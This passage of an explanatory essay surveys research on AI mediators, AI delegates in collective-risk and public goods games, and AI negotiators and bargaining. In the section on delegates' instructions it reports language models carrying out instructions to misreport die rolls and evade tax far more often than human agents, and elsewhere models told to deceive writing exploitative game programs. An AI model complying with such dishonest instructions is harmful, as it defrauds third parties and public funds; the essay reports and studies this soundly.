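It is less clear whether personalised AI would help. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model of how people adapt their language to an AI. In the model, people who share an AI can drift towards one norm, while giving each writer a personal AI can preserve their differences. However, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) simulated group opinion and found that personalised models swayed opinions most and neutral ones least. Personal assistants might therefore preserve the variety of opinions in a group while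 influencing each member more. Both results come from models of people, so real users may behave differently.

Evidence on whether AI makes political opinions more alike is mixed. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), people talked to a language model about American politics or AI policy for about ten minutes, and 44% said the conversation had changed their views. Democrats and Republicans did not move detectably closer together, although they do in deliberative polls, where people read balanced material and then discuss the issues with one another. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did converge, but on personal decisions such as how to invest. AI seems to make what people write and invent more alike, but there is no good evidence yet that it does the same to partisan views.

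Groups can partly protect themselves. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) cites research in which groups found better solutions when split into loosely connected subgroups. Each subgroup had time to develop its own ideas before a popular one took over.

### Who decides what counts as common ground

A mediator can influence the result without deliberately favouring a side. In the charity experiment, groups with an AI facilitator gave up to 5.5 percentage points less to the Global Fund for Women than groups without one, although the overall level of agreement was about the same. Parisi and colleagues think this happened because the facilitator kept repeating the splits people proposed, which made unusual proposals seem more reasonable. They weren't looking for this effect in advance, so the finding needs to be replicated, but the participants'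 satisfaction would not have revealed it.

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects to the Habermas Machine on broader grounds. A language model generated its questions from a few examples, and its designers removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Participants wrote in private and never argued with one another. In his view, this design reduces citizens to supplying and rating opinions, while a large technology company decides what deliberation is for.

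Defenders can reply that a human mediator also chooses which points to emphasise, and that a machine's choices are easier to study. Tessler and colleagues looked for signs that groups shifted in the direction the machine's statements leaned, and found none. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) also notes that someone could instruct the same system to bring out disagreements instead. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) looks for voting rules that would guarantee minorities some influence in every possible deliberation, a guarantee that the example with statements A, B and C shows is missing. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the rankings the machine predicted for them, so they can correct mistakes. That would matter most to people who write in non-standard English, whose preferences a model may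 predict less well.

These replies answer the objection about bias better than the one about power. People voting on four statements can reject them all, but they can't choose one that nobody wrote. The most convincing answer so far comes from a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes how representatives of both sides jointly reviewed the questions, the AI-assisted statements and the results at each stage before moving on, and participants then voted on the final statements. This takes longer than 15 minutes a question, but it gives the people affected some control over the agenda as well as the wording.

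### Agreement and accuracy

A group can agree on something false. If five people all believe that crime has doubled when it has fallen, the Habermas Machine will probably write a statement on crime that all five endorse. Its designers say that it does no fact-checking and that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) likewise describes it as a tool for people who are already informed.

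One reply is that many political questions are mainly about values, so there is no correct answer for the group to miss. Whether 16-year-olds should vote is largely a question of values, but whether a new prison would reduce crime is a question of fact. Another reply is that mediation can come after participants hear expert evidence, as in ordinary citizens' assemblies. Tessler and colleagues also suggest an AI assistant that would inform people before they write their opinions. This could bring back the problem of the shared adviser, since everyone would learn the facts from the same source.

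Some critics doubt that agreement should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself did not want deliberation steered towards consensus. The designers answer that people can endorse a statement that sets out their disagreement fairly. This is a reasonable defence of the statements, but it fits less well with treating convergence of opinion as a success.

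The case for treating agreement as a sign of accuracy is stronger for context notes, which rely on it. Suppose each side accepts 20% of false notes and 60% of true ones. If the two sides judge independently, both accept 4% of the false notes (0.2 × 0.2) and 36% of the true ones (0.6 × 0.6). With equal numbers of true and false notes, requiring both sides to accept a note raises the ratio of true to false notes displayed from 3:1 to 9:1, but many true notes never appear. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were rated entirely accurate. AI was not yet writing notes at the time.

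The calculation fails if both sides make the same mistakes. If they accept exactly the same false notes, requiring both to agree removes none of them. The largest AI writer trains partly on what raters have liked before, so it could learn over time to write notes that both sides find convincing, whether or not they are correct. And if raters on the left and the right start asking the same chatbot whether a note is correct, their agreement will mostly reflect the chatbot's answer.

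## AI delegates in collective action problems

Members of a group can correctly agree on all the facts and still fail to act. The four players in the public goods game are an example. Neither better advice nor delegates that only maximise each owner's tokens would help them.

Delegation could change the outcome because a player sets up her delegate in advance and can't interfere once the game has started, which makes the delegate a commitment device.

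Such a commitment might make her own behaviour more consistent. People often start a joint effort in good faith, then stop contributing when they see somebody else slacking, because they are angry or don't want to look like fools. A delegate carries on with the plan she made while she was calm, and this works even if nobody else knows she has one. The commitment might also change what the others do. If they know that her delegate will contribute only if theirs do, they know that slacking would lose them her contribution as well. But this requires them to see her instructions and trust the delegate to follow them, which is much harder to arrange.

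### The collective-risk dilemma

Much of the research on delegates uses the collective-risk dilemma, a game designed to study climate policy. Six players each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared account and then sees what the others gave. If the account holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep what they have left. If it holds less, a disaster wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability *p*.

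A fair share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. If everyone gives that much, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise ends with nothing, which is 40 × (1 − *p*) on average. The two results are equally good when

40 × (1 − *p*) = 20

which makes *p* one half. Above that, the group does better by paying, and below it, the group does better on average by taking its chances.

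| Risk of disaster (*p*) | Average kept if nobody gives | Kept if everyone gives 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 28 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 20 |

A cautious player might still prefer a certain 20 to an average of 28 that comes with a 30% chance of ending with nothing.

Now suppose that *p* is 0.9 and that five of the players have given 24 each. The account holds 120, so the sixth player can give nothing and keep all 40, while the others keep 16. Each of the five still did better by giving, because if any one of them had given nothing, the group would have missed the target and that player would have kept only 4 on average. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) prove in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that, unless disaster is certain, a player who gives less than another in the same game always earns more on average, whether or not the group succeeds.

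Free riding is risky, though. If the other five give only their fair shares, the account stops at 100, and the free rider has a 90% chance of losing everything along with them. So unlike in the public goods game, giving can be in a player's own interest, if she expects her share to decide whether the group reaches the target. If she expects the others to give nothing, she should give nothing too, because even her whole 40 would leave the account far short of 120. Each player therefore has to guess what the others will do, and has a reason to hold back at first to see who gives. In the original experiment, half of the human groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

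### Choosing a delegate before the game

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) set the risk at 90% and compared people who played for themselves with people who sent a delegate. The delegates were very simple programs, not language models. Some participants chose one of five ready-made delegates, which the experimenters identified only by letters. Three gave a fixed 0, 2 or 4 units every round. A "compensator" gave only if the other five players had together given 10 units or less in the previous round, and a "reciprocal" delegate gave only if they had given 10 or more.

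Other participants customised a delegate by setting a threshold and choosing how much it would give in the first round and, in later rounds, above, at and below that threshold. In both versions, participants could not change their decision during the ten rounds. The researchers also formed mixed groups of three people and three delegates, copying the delegates from customised groups that had succeeded.

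| Who played | Number of groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 66.7% |
| Ready-made delegates | 15 | 87% |
| Customised delegates | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three delegates | 16 | 68.8% |

If three more of the 15 groups with ready-made delegates had failed, their advantage would have disappeared, so these results are promising but weak evidence.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues explain this result by describing delegation as a commitment device. People who played for themselves mostly gave 2 units in the first round, but many then waited to see what the others would do and made up the difference late, if at all. People who delegated could not change course after a disappointing round. They also chose fairly generous delegates, and only about 8% of the customised ones never gave anything. This is a little surprising, because in earlier experiments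 people who delegated to another person tended to pick someone who would act selfishly for them, which let them feel less to blame.

A program doesn't act out of anger, but its owner can program it to retaliate. Suppose five reciprocal delegates open with 2 units each and the sixth delegate never gives. For each reciprocal delegate, the other five players' contributions total 8 units, which is below 10, so it stops giving. The account never exceeds 10 units. Five people acting in anger could hardly have done worse, so the benefit of committing in advance depends a good deal on what people commit to.

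The mixed groups did about as well as people alone, perhaps because half the players could still react. In the groups that failed, 80% of the people thought that humans had contributed more than the delegates, although the delegates had contributed slightly more.

Most people who had used a delegate would have preferred to play the next game themselves, though those who had customised theirs were more willing to delegate again. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that unequal earnings may be the reason. Payoffs varied more in the groups with delegates, and someone whose delegate gave 4 units in every round would have ended with little or nothing even when the group succeeded, and could not have intervened.

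### Why fixed delegates miss the target

A larger experiment was less encouraging. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) put 460 people into groups of four, with a target of 80 units and a risk of 50%. Some groups played directly. In the others, each person programmed a delegate by filling in a table. It set the delegate's first contribution, its responses to the others' average in the previous round, and the total at which it would switch to a second set of responses. Some groups could give only 0, 2 or 4 units per round, and the rest any whole number from 0 to 4.

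The delegates contributed in more rounds than people did. But with the finer choices, 91% of the groups playing directly reached the target, compared with about half of the groups with delegates. With the coarser choices, the success rates did not clearly differ.

The delegates' groups collected roughly enough on average, but their totals varied widely. With the coarser choices, they averaged 92 units in the first game and almost exactly the target of 80 in an unannounced second game. One group's surplus does not count toward another group's total, so half of the groups could fall short even when the average meets the target.

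Groups that miss the target end up with the least when they miss it narrowly. If a group collects 78 units, its members have given 19.5 each on average and have 20.5 left, which they lose half the time, so they end up with about 10 each on average. They would have averaged 20 each if they had contributed 2 more units between them, or if none of them had given anything.

People who play directly can prevent a near miss. Suppose the account holds 70 units after nine rounds. Four people can see that they need 10 more, and if each gives 3, the group finishes with 82. Four delegates instructed to match the others' last contribution of 2 units will finish with 78. Their owners could tell them to switch strategy at a certain total, but the table had no place for the round number. The delegates therefore could not distinguish a total of 70 after seven rounds, which is ahead of schedule, from the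 same total after nine, which is behind.

An earlier theoretical model, presented by Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) in *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, was more favorable to delegation. It assumed that people who play directly make slips during the game, while people who delegate make slips only beforehand, by choosing or programming the wrong delegate. With a risk of 90%, groups that chose ready-made delegates succeeded more often than groups that played directly, as long as the chance of a slip was below about 45%. For groups that programmed their own delegates, the limit was about 16%. However, the people in the model follow the same five simple rules as the delegates, so they cannot check the account before the last round and contribute what is missing. The ability to do this probably explains much of the success of direct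 play with finer choices.

The strongest evidence for delegates comes from the surprise second game. After a failure, people with delegates raised their contributions, while groups playing directly tended to give even less. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that players without delegates were punishing free riders. Between the games, people with delegates could see how the others had set theirs up, which may have shown them that the shortfall was a mistake and not an attempt to cheat. Only seven of the directly playing groups failed the first game, so this comparison is fragile, but it is consistent with the idea that delegating keeps people calm.

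The two experiments differed in group size, risk and the choices available, so it is hard to say why delegates did better in one. Terrucha and colleagues think the finer choices may have helped people who played directly stay on good terms, since giving 1 unit provokes the others less than giving nothing. Tom Lenaerts, who led the research, told his university, VUB in Brussels, that delegating works only if people keep thinking about how they configure their delegates. A delegate that could count rounds and read the account, as a language model can, would also help.

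### Language models in the same dilemma

In October 2026, Huynh and colleagues published the results of 3,950 games in which language models played the six-player version. They tested five models of the kind companies might use to run many agents at once, and varied the risk from 0 to 100% in 10-point steps. The table shows the results when all six players were copies of the same model. The best possible payoff, averaged over the eleven risk levels, is 25.5 units.

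| Model | Units given per player at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

All the models except Grok contributed roughly a fair share whenever there was any risk, and almost the same amount at a 10% risk as at 90%. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when there was no risk to protect against. Grok kept contributing to accounts that had already passed the target. Qwen typically gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. If every player did this, the group would contribute 108 units and miss the target. At a 90% risk, each player would then keep 22 units one time in ten, an average of 2.2, which is less than if nobody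 had contributed.

When Huynh and colleagues separately asked the Claude, Gemini and GPT models which strategy would earn more, the models mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed. But in the game they contributed the same amount whatever the risk, so ignorance doesn't fully explain their behavior. A very cautious player might contribute a fair share even at low risk, but caution can't explain contributing at zero risk.

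Part of the problem was the instructions, which called the shared account a "climate account" and never stated the player's goal. When the researchers added that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk but still gave about 20 units at a risk of 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna began to respond properly to the size of the risk, giving about 8 units at 10% and 20 at 90%.

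A delegate that habitually contributes a fair share would serve its owner well when the risk is high and the other players do the same, but less well when they don't. When the other five players never gave anything, which put the target out of reach, the models still gave away between 8 and 31 of their 40 units on average. Some of this giving is excusable because the models had to learn how their partners behaved, but Qwen and Grok kept giving long after success had become impossible.

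Mixed groups also showed that contributing exactly the fair share leaves little margin for error. Groups of six Gemini players reached the target every time, but five Gemini players with one Qwen player did so in only 11 of 30 games. Five players who give 20 units and one who gives 18 collect 118, two short of the target. The Claude players gave about 21 each, so five of them and a Qwen player collect about 122, and such groups usually succeeded. A delegate that aimed slightly above its fair share would help protect the group against small shortfalls, though each owner would prefer that someone else's delegate contribute the extra.

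Competition between delegates might help or hurt cooperation. Huynh and colleagues simulated a process in which models that earn more replace models that earn less. When the whole population was a single group of six, the process favoured Qwen, which tended to give less than the others in its group. At a risk of 90%, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed new groups at random, the process favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. So if people judge a delegate only by whether it earned more than the others in its group, they may end up with one that leaves the whole group worse off.

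### When more reasoning means less cooperation

Several models with better reasoning made a different mistake in an experiment from early 2025. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. Members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other in only one of the groups.

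Llama 3.3, an ordinary language model, gave an average of 18.7 tokens per round, about as much as people had given in a similar experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini, which works through a problem step by step before it answers, averaged only 5.4 and gave 5 or fewer in about 69% of its decisions. In one explanation, it wrote that the "optimal strategy to maximize personal gain in this setting is to free-ride".

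This was the correct choice for each copy individually, but it left all seven worse off. Copies of o1-mini earned just under the 40 tokens per round that everyone gets if nobody contributes. Copies of Llama earned about 47, and full cooperation would have earned each copy 52.

These models are old, and two of the reasoning models played only one game because of the cost. Reasoning also did not always lead to free riding, since o3-mini, a reasoning model set to medium effort, never gave as little as 5 tokens and always joined the group with rewards and punishments. But the instructions left the goal open, and a model that takes its own payoff as the goal and reasons well has no reason to cooperate unless something changes the payoffs.

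Adding a few very generous delegates helps somewhat. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, ran public goods games with groups of ten agents, most of them language models. Contributions usually fell from round to round. One program that always gave everything it had stopped the decline, and two reversed it. But the language models gave less, relative to what they expected from the group, when these generous programs were present. The programs also had no significant effect on how the models later played a single round with strangers. The effect therefore lasts only while someone keeps funding the generous delegates. In this game, each token given returned 0.3 tokens to the giver, so a generous delegate's owner would lose 0.7 tokens for each one it gave.

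### What people ask their delegates to do

A delegate's behaviour also depends on its owner's instructions, and some ways of giving instructions make it easier to ask for dishonest behaviour. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with die rolls. Participants saw a series of rolls and earned 1 cent for each point they reported, so reporting a 2 as a 6 earned an extra 4 cents.

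When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they wrote rules telling a program what to report for each possible roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they trained a program by choosing one of three sets of example reports, about half chose the honest set. Some participants only had to turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them profit from a lie without spelling it out, and just 15% turned it all the way to accuracy.

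In another part of the research, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not clearly ask the model to cheat more than they asked the human to. The language models complied about 95% of the time when told to cheat as much as possible, but human agents often refused and reported honestly, even though they would have earned more by following instructions.

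Köbis and colleagues also found that AI models carried out dishonest instructions more often than human agents in a task about paying tax, another collective action problem. Participants earned money and had to declare it, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. The models carried out about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25 to 40% of the most dishonest instructions.

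The four models in these experiments came out in 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. General reminders about honesty had little effect on most of the four in the die task. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the user's instructions, worked best, but this is awkward in practice because someone has to write a new ban for every task.

These results seem to conflict with the generosity people showed when choosing delegates for the collective-risk dilemma. One likely reason is that those people had to decide exactly how much their delegates would give, much like the participants who wrote rules for the die program. Free riding in that game also involves no lie, and it can easily hurt the free rider. A taxpayer who tells her agent to "get my bill as low as possible" is more like the participants who used the dial. If she had to approve each deduction,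 she would find it harder to avoid knowing what she had asked for.

Secretly handing decisions to a language model does not necessarily cause harm. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* describes an experiment in which people could let a model make their decisions in games with others. Participants delegated 41% of the time when their partners couldn't tell whether they had, and average payoffs were about the same as when everyone knew they were dealing with a person.

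However, many people don't want a delegate. After doing the task both with and without one, 74% of participants in the experiments with written instructions said they would rather do it themselves next time. Köbis and colleagues regard this preference as a safeguard against dishonesty and recommend that people always have the option not to delegate. But it is also an obstacle to solving collective action problems with delegates, because a commitment device only works if people use it.

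### Delegates that can read each other's instructions

In most of these experiments, players could not see the other delegates' instructions before the first game, so a commitment could help the player who made it stick to a plan but could not influence anyone else's choice of delegate. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed what happens if players submit computer programs that can read each other's code.

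His example was the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one of them defects, she earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Defecting therefore pays more, whatever the other player does. Now suppose each player submits a program with these instructions:

If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

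The programs match, so both cooperate and each player earns 3 points. If one player submits a different program, the other program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1 point. Neither player can gain by changing only her own program, which game theorists call a program equilibrium.

The same method works for four players with 10 tokens each. As in the conditional pledge, each delegate gives all 10 if the other three have identical code, and otherwise gives nothing. If all four players send this program, each ends with 20 tokens. A player who sends a different one ends with 10 at most, because the other three keep their tokens, so even selfish players have no reason to free ride.

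Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, explains why this idea has had little practical success. Exact matching fails if two programs differ by a single comma, even if they would behave identically, so delegates from two different companies would never match. A more flexible program could try to prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate. Researchers have made this work for programs written in a special logical language, but Glass considers it hopeless for ordinary programs, whose authors may have written them to mislead.

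A program can also run the other program to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever reaches a decision. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this problem. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise, it copies what the other program would do against it. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations stops after 20 steps on average, always at a decision to cooperate, so both of them cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 5% of the time.

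Analysing an opponent's code is harder in practice than in theory. In a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, those that tried to analyse it did so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random.

Language models could help because they can read an unfamiliar program and predict what it will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this with 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Models had to predict from a program's code whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, even after the researchers removed comments and revealing names from the code. Programs that involved chance were harder to predict.

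Reading another delegate correctly 88% of the time is impressive but too low for a group. If four delegates each have to read the other three, they make 12 readings. If the errors are independent, all 12 are right only about 22% of the time (0.88¹²), and a single misreading could be enough to break the deal. Current models would probably do better, and so would delegates whose owners had written them to be easy to read.

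Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs to play against each other, and let them revise the programs after seeing the opponent's last version. Some of the models were told to deceive when it would benefit them. Their programs included feints and more attempts at exploitation, but did not earn much more than their opponents. So readable code seems to offer some protection against tricks, at least from the one model that wrote all these programs.

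In Glass's game, each player's strategy is a short document in plain language instead of code. One player at a time has a sum of money and can either keep it or share it equally with another player. A language model reads both players' documents and determines whether the strategy of the player with the money is to keep or share. In a tournament of nine strategies, the best one shared with exactly those players who would share with it. Always sharing came eighth, and always keeping the money came last.

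This supports the idea that conditional cooperation does well when everyone can read everyone else's strategy. However, Glass chose the nine strategies, and most of them were conditional in some way. He also assumed that an extra dollar matters less the more a player already has, so players lose little by sharing. With the sum he used, receiving one share makes up for giving about five. In addition, when two players each share only if the other would, sharing and keeping are both consistent with their strategies. The language model settled on sharing, though the documents didn't require it.

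Cartels could use such delegates too, and Köbis and colleagues mention a program for setting rents that has already engaged in unlawful price fixing.

Readable instructions are also useless unless the delegate follows them. In Glass's tournament, the document is the strategy, so nobody can write one thing and do another. In ordinary life, someone could publish a cooperative description and run a selfish delegate. Publishing the language model itself would not help much, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can interpret reliably. A language model could instead write a short program to play the game, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments. Other players could then inspect and test the program, but it might handle a shortfall in the last round no better than the delegates that people programmed for themselves. The players would also still need someone they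 all trust to confirm that the program they read is the one running.

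## AI negotiators and the cost of reaching agreements

In the experiments with delegates, the researchers decided who played and what each player could offer. Outside such experiments, people have to find partners, settle terms and check that everyone keeps to them, and these transaction costs are often more than an agreement is worth. If AI agents handled most of these tasks, many more agreements might be worth making.

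### The builder and her neighbours

Suppose a builder would save $3,000 by starting work at six instead of eight each morning for a month. Ten households would hear the noise, and each would put up with it for $200, or $2,000 in all. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the builder can pay each household $250, which leaves her $500 better off and each household $50 better off. If she has a right to make noise, the neighbours would have to pay her at least $3,000 to start later. Quiet isn't worth that much to them, so she starts at six.

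Now suppose the early start would save her only $1,500. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, buying their consent would cost her more than she would save. If she has a right to make noise, they can pay her $1,700 to wait until eight. So the right determines who pays whom, but either way the noise happens only when it is worth more to the builder than it costs the neighbours.

The economist Ronald Coase made this point about conflicts in general. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* summarises his argument that a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private deal without regulation if bargaining were cheap and easy. Coase knew that it usually isn't. When the early start saves $3,000, the deal creates $1,000 of value for the eleven parties to share. If finding, persuading and signing up each household costs $120 in time and fees, the total is $1,200, which is more than the deal is worth,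 so nobody pursues it. The town then bans noise before eight at every site, which suits some streets and not others.

An agent could cut these costs at each stage. It could work out which households are within earshot and ask all their agents for a price at the same time. It could draft ten agreements with different terms, such as no drilling on the morning of a child's exam. It could use a noise meter to check when work started each day. To enforce the agreement, it could put the money in escrow, an account that a third party controls until both sides have done their part, and refund the neighbours for any morning when drilling began too early. If all this cost $5 per household, $950 of the $1,000 would be left.

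Obadia (2026), a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, says AI is already "collapsing" the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements. This is plausible for finding partners and drafting agreements but premature for enforcement, which still depends on courts and on evidence of what happened, for example on a building site.

### Bargaining at scale

Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines everyone having an agent that knows their preferences in great detail. The agent of a family whose child has asthma might charge diesel trucks for using their street. A delivery company's agent would compare the charge with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, everyone's agents would drop their prices at once. The agents of 10,000 people living near a factory could also act as a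 group and ask a single price for accepting more pollution.

Holdouts are a problem. If nine households have accepted $250 each, the builder has $750 of her saving left, and the tenth can demand nearly all $750 for noise that costs it $200. If several households try this, the deal collapses.

Krier's remedy is a bargaining club. Each household privately enters the lowest payment it would accept, and software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at a common price. He argues that exaggerating would then be pointless, because it could block the deal but wouldn't raise a household's own payment. This isn't quite right if every household has to agree, because the common price then can't be lower than the highest figure entered. If nine households would accept $200 and one needs $250, that household can enter $290 and raise everyone's payment to that amount. The total of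 $2,900 is still less than the builder's saving, so the deal remains possible and the household can gain by exaggerating.

He also suggests making people pay a regular tax on the value they claim, so that someone who claims a higher value for her quiet pays more. This would discourage bluffing, but it would also tax a family with a newborn more heavily for honestly reporting how much they value quiet.

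Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more cautious in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), which analyses markets where buyers and sellers use agents. They expect agents to search more widely and bargain for longer because an agent's time costs so little. Agents could also make some private questions safe to ask. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave because the employer could infer something from the question. If both sides' agents always ask every legally permitted question, the employer learns nothing about the applicant from being asked.

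Making it easier to act also causes congestion. When AI makes it easy to write a tailored job application, employers receive too many to read properly. If an agent can demand compensation for a fraction of a cent, the builder may receive demands from thousands of households that can't hear her. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with fees or identity checks, which would deliberately bring back some transaction costs. A reader of Krier's essay made the related point that the effort someone puts into overcoming an obstacle can show how much they care.

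Who supplies the agent also matters. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring themselves from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. The platform's agent may work better on that platform, but it may also steer people towards whatever the platform wants to sell. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research in which platforms and sellers learned, without coordinating, to exploit the biases of shopping agents.

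Even good agents may not bring prices down. Price differences largely persisted after the internet made searching easy, though many economists had expected them to disappear. Sellers may respond to capable agents by making their prices more confusing. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that whether people end up better off overall is an open empirical question.

### What free bargaining cannot do

Even if bargaining took no time, effort or money and the builder had only one neighbour, they could still miss a deal that would benefit them both, because neither knows what the early start is worth to the other. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can always avoid this if both sides take part voluntarily, either side might value the early start more, and nobody else contributes money.

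Let *v* be what permission to start early is worth to the builder and *c* what the noise costs the neighbour, both in thousands of dollars. Each knows only their own figure, and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Ideally, they would make a deal whenever *v* is greater than *c*. For a given *v*, the gain averages *v*²/2 over all possible values of *c*, and averaging that over all values of *v* gives 1/6, or about $167.

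However, the builder has a reason to understate *v* and the neighbour has a reason to overstate *c*. One way to make honesty safe is for the builder to pay the *c* that the neighbour reports and the neighbour to receive the *v* that the builder reports. Neither can then improve their price by lying. But the neighbour receives more than the builder pays, so somebody else has to supply the difference, *v* − *c*, which equals the whole gain from the deal. According to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, the theorem holds because the gains from trade don't cover what both sides need to receive to be honest. The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* points out that a mediator can't solve the problem either unless it subsidises the deal.

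Without a subsidy, the best procedure produces a deal only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. In one version, each side submits a sealed price, and if the builder's offer is at least as high as the neighbour's demand, the price is set halfway between them. In equilibrium, the builder offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the neighbour demands 2*c*/3 + 1/4. If *v* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.6, she offers about $617 and he demands $650, so they lose a deal that would have created $200 of value.

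To find the average gain, let *d* be the difference *v* − *c*. Positive differences occur with density 1 − *d*, so the average gain is

∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d*, from 1/4 to 1 = 1/6 − 5/192 = 9/64

| Procedure | When they make a deal | Average gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully efficient, with a subsidy | *v* is greater than *c* | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best procedure without a subsidy | *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
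| Fixed price of 1/2 | *c* is below 1/2 and *v* is above it | 1/8 | 75% |

The best unsubsidised procedure therefore misses 44% of the worthwhile deals but loses only about 16% of the possible gain, because the missed deals are the less valuable ones. This loss is modest compared with the ten-household example, in which transaction costs prevented the deal, so the theorem is a poor reason to dismiss Krier's idea.

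The theorem does weaken the claim that the starting right affects only who pays. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, applied a generalised version of it to Coase's argument and found that, under similar assumptions, the most efficient procedure always favours leaving things as they are. So even with free bargaining, there will be somewhat less noise if the neighbours start with a right to quiet than if the builder starts with a right to drill.

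Verified information could reduce the loss, because the theorem assumes that nobody can prove what a deal is worth to them. Suppose a trusted system reads the builder's schedule, wage bills and loan terms, and certifies that *v* is 0.8. The builder can then make the neighbour a standing offer of $800, which he will accept whenever *c* is below 0.8. This is fully efficient, but the neighbour gets the entire gain, so the builder has no reason to share her records unless he offers some evidence too.

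Rough evidence may be enough. If records show that *v* is at least 0.7 and *c* is at most 0.6, a price of $650 suits both sides whatever the exact figures are. But no document records how much someone minds being woken at six. A work rota can confirm that the neighbour is a nurse on night shifts, but not how much she values her sleep. Verification should therefore help more with deals between companies than with disputes between neighbours.

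### Mediators, arbitrators and auditors

Forethought has sketched a design for automated negotiation that would use private information without exposing it. Each person tells her own delegate what she wants, and the delegate asks questions when it is unsure. The delegates then talk to a neutral mediator, which can hear each side's information without passing it on. The mediator looks for a deal that everyone being represented would like, and each delegate brings the proposal back with an explanation of why it would be hard to get more.

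The builder might tell the mediator in confidence that she needs early starts only in the first two weeks, and a neighbour might say that he will be away for one of those weeks. The mediator could then suggest dates that suit both without telling either why. The theorem implies that people will sometimes still gain by misleading the mediator. Forethought accepts this and aims to make such cases rare or hard to recognise.

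Its design for arbitration covers broken agreements. An AI arbitrator reads the contract at the start, and both sides confirm that it has understood the terms. If they later disagree, it gathers documents, questions each side, explains its decision and releases the money in escrow. The loser can pay a small fee for a more thorough automated review or a larger one to involve people, and can ultimately go to court. No lawyer would take a dispute between the builder and a neighbour over a $25 refund, so whether they trust each other enough to sign may depend on having cheap arbitration.

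Confidential monitoring lets one party check another's conduct without seeing its records. Suppose the neighbours want to know whether the builder used the early hours only for the work she described. The two sides agree on the questions, and an AI auditor reads her time sheets and delivery notes. It reports its answers and whether it had enough access to be confident in them, then deletes the data. Forethought hopes that much stronger versions could eventually verify agreements between countries.

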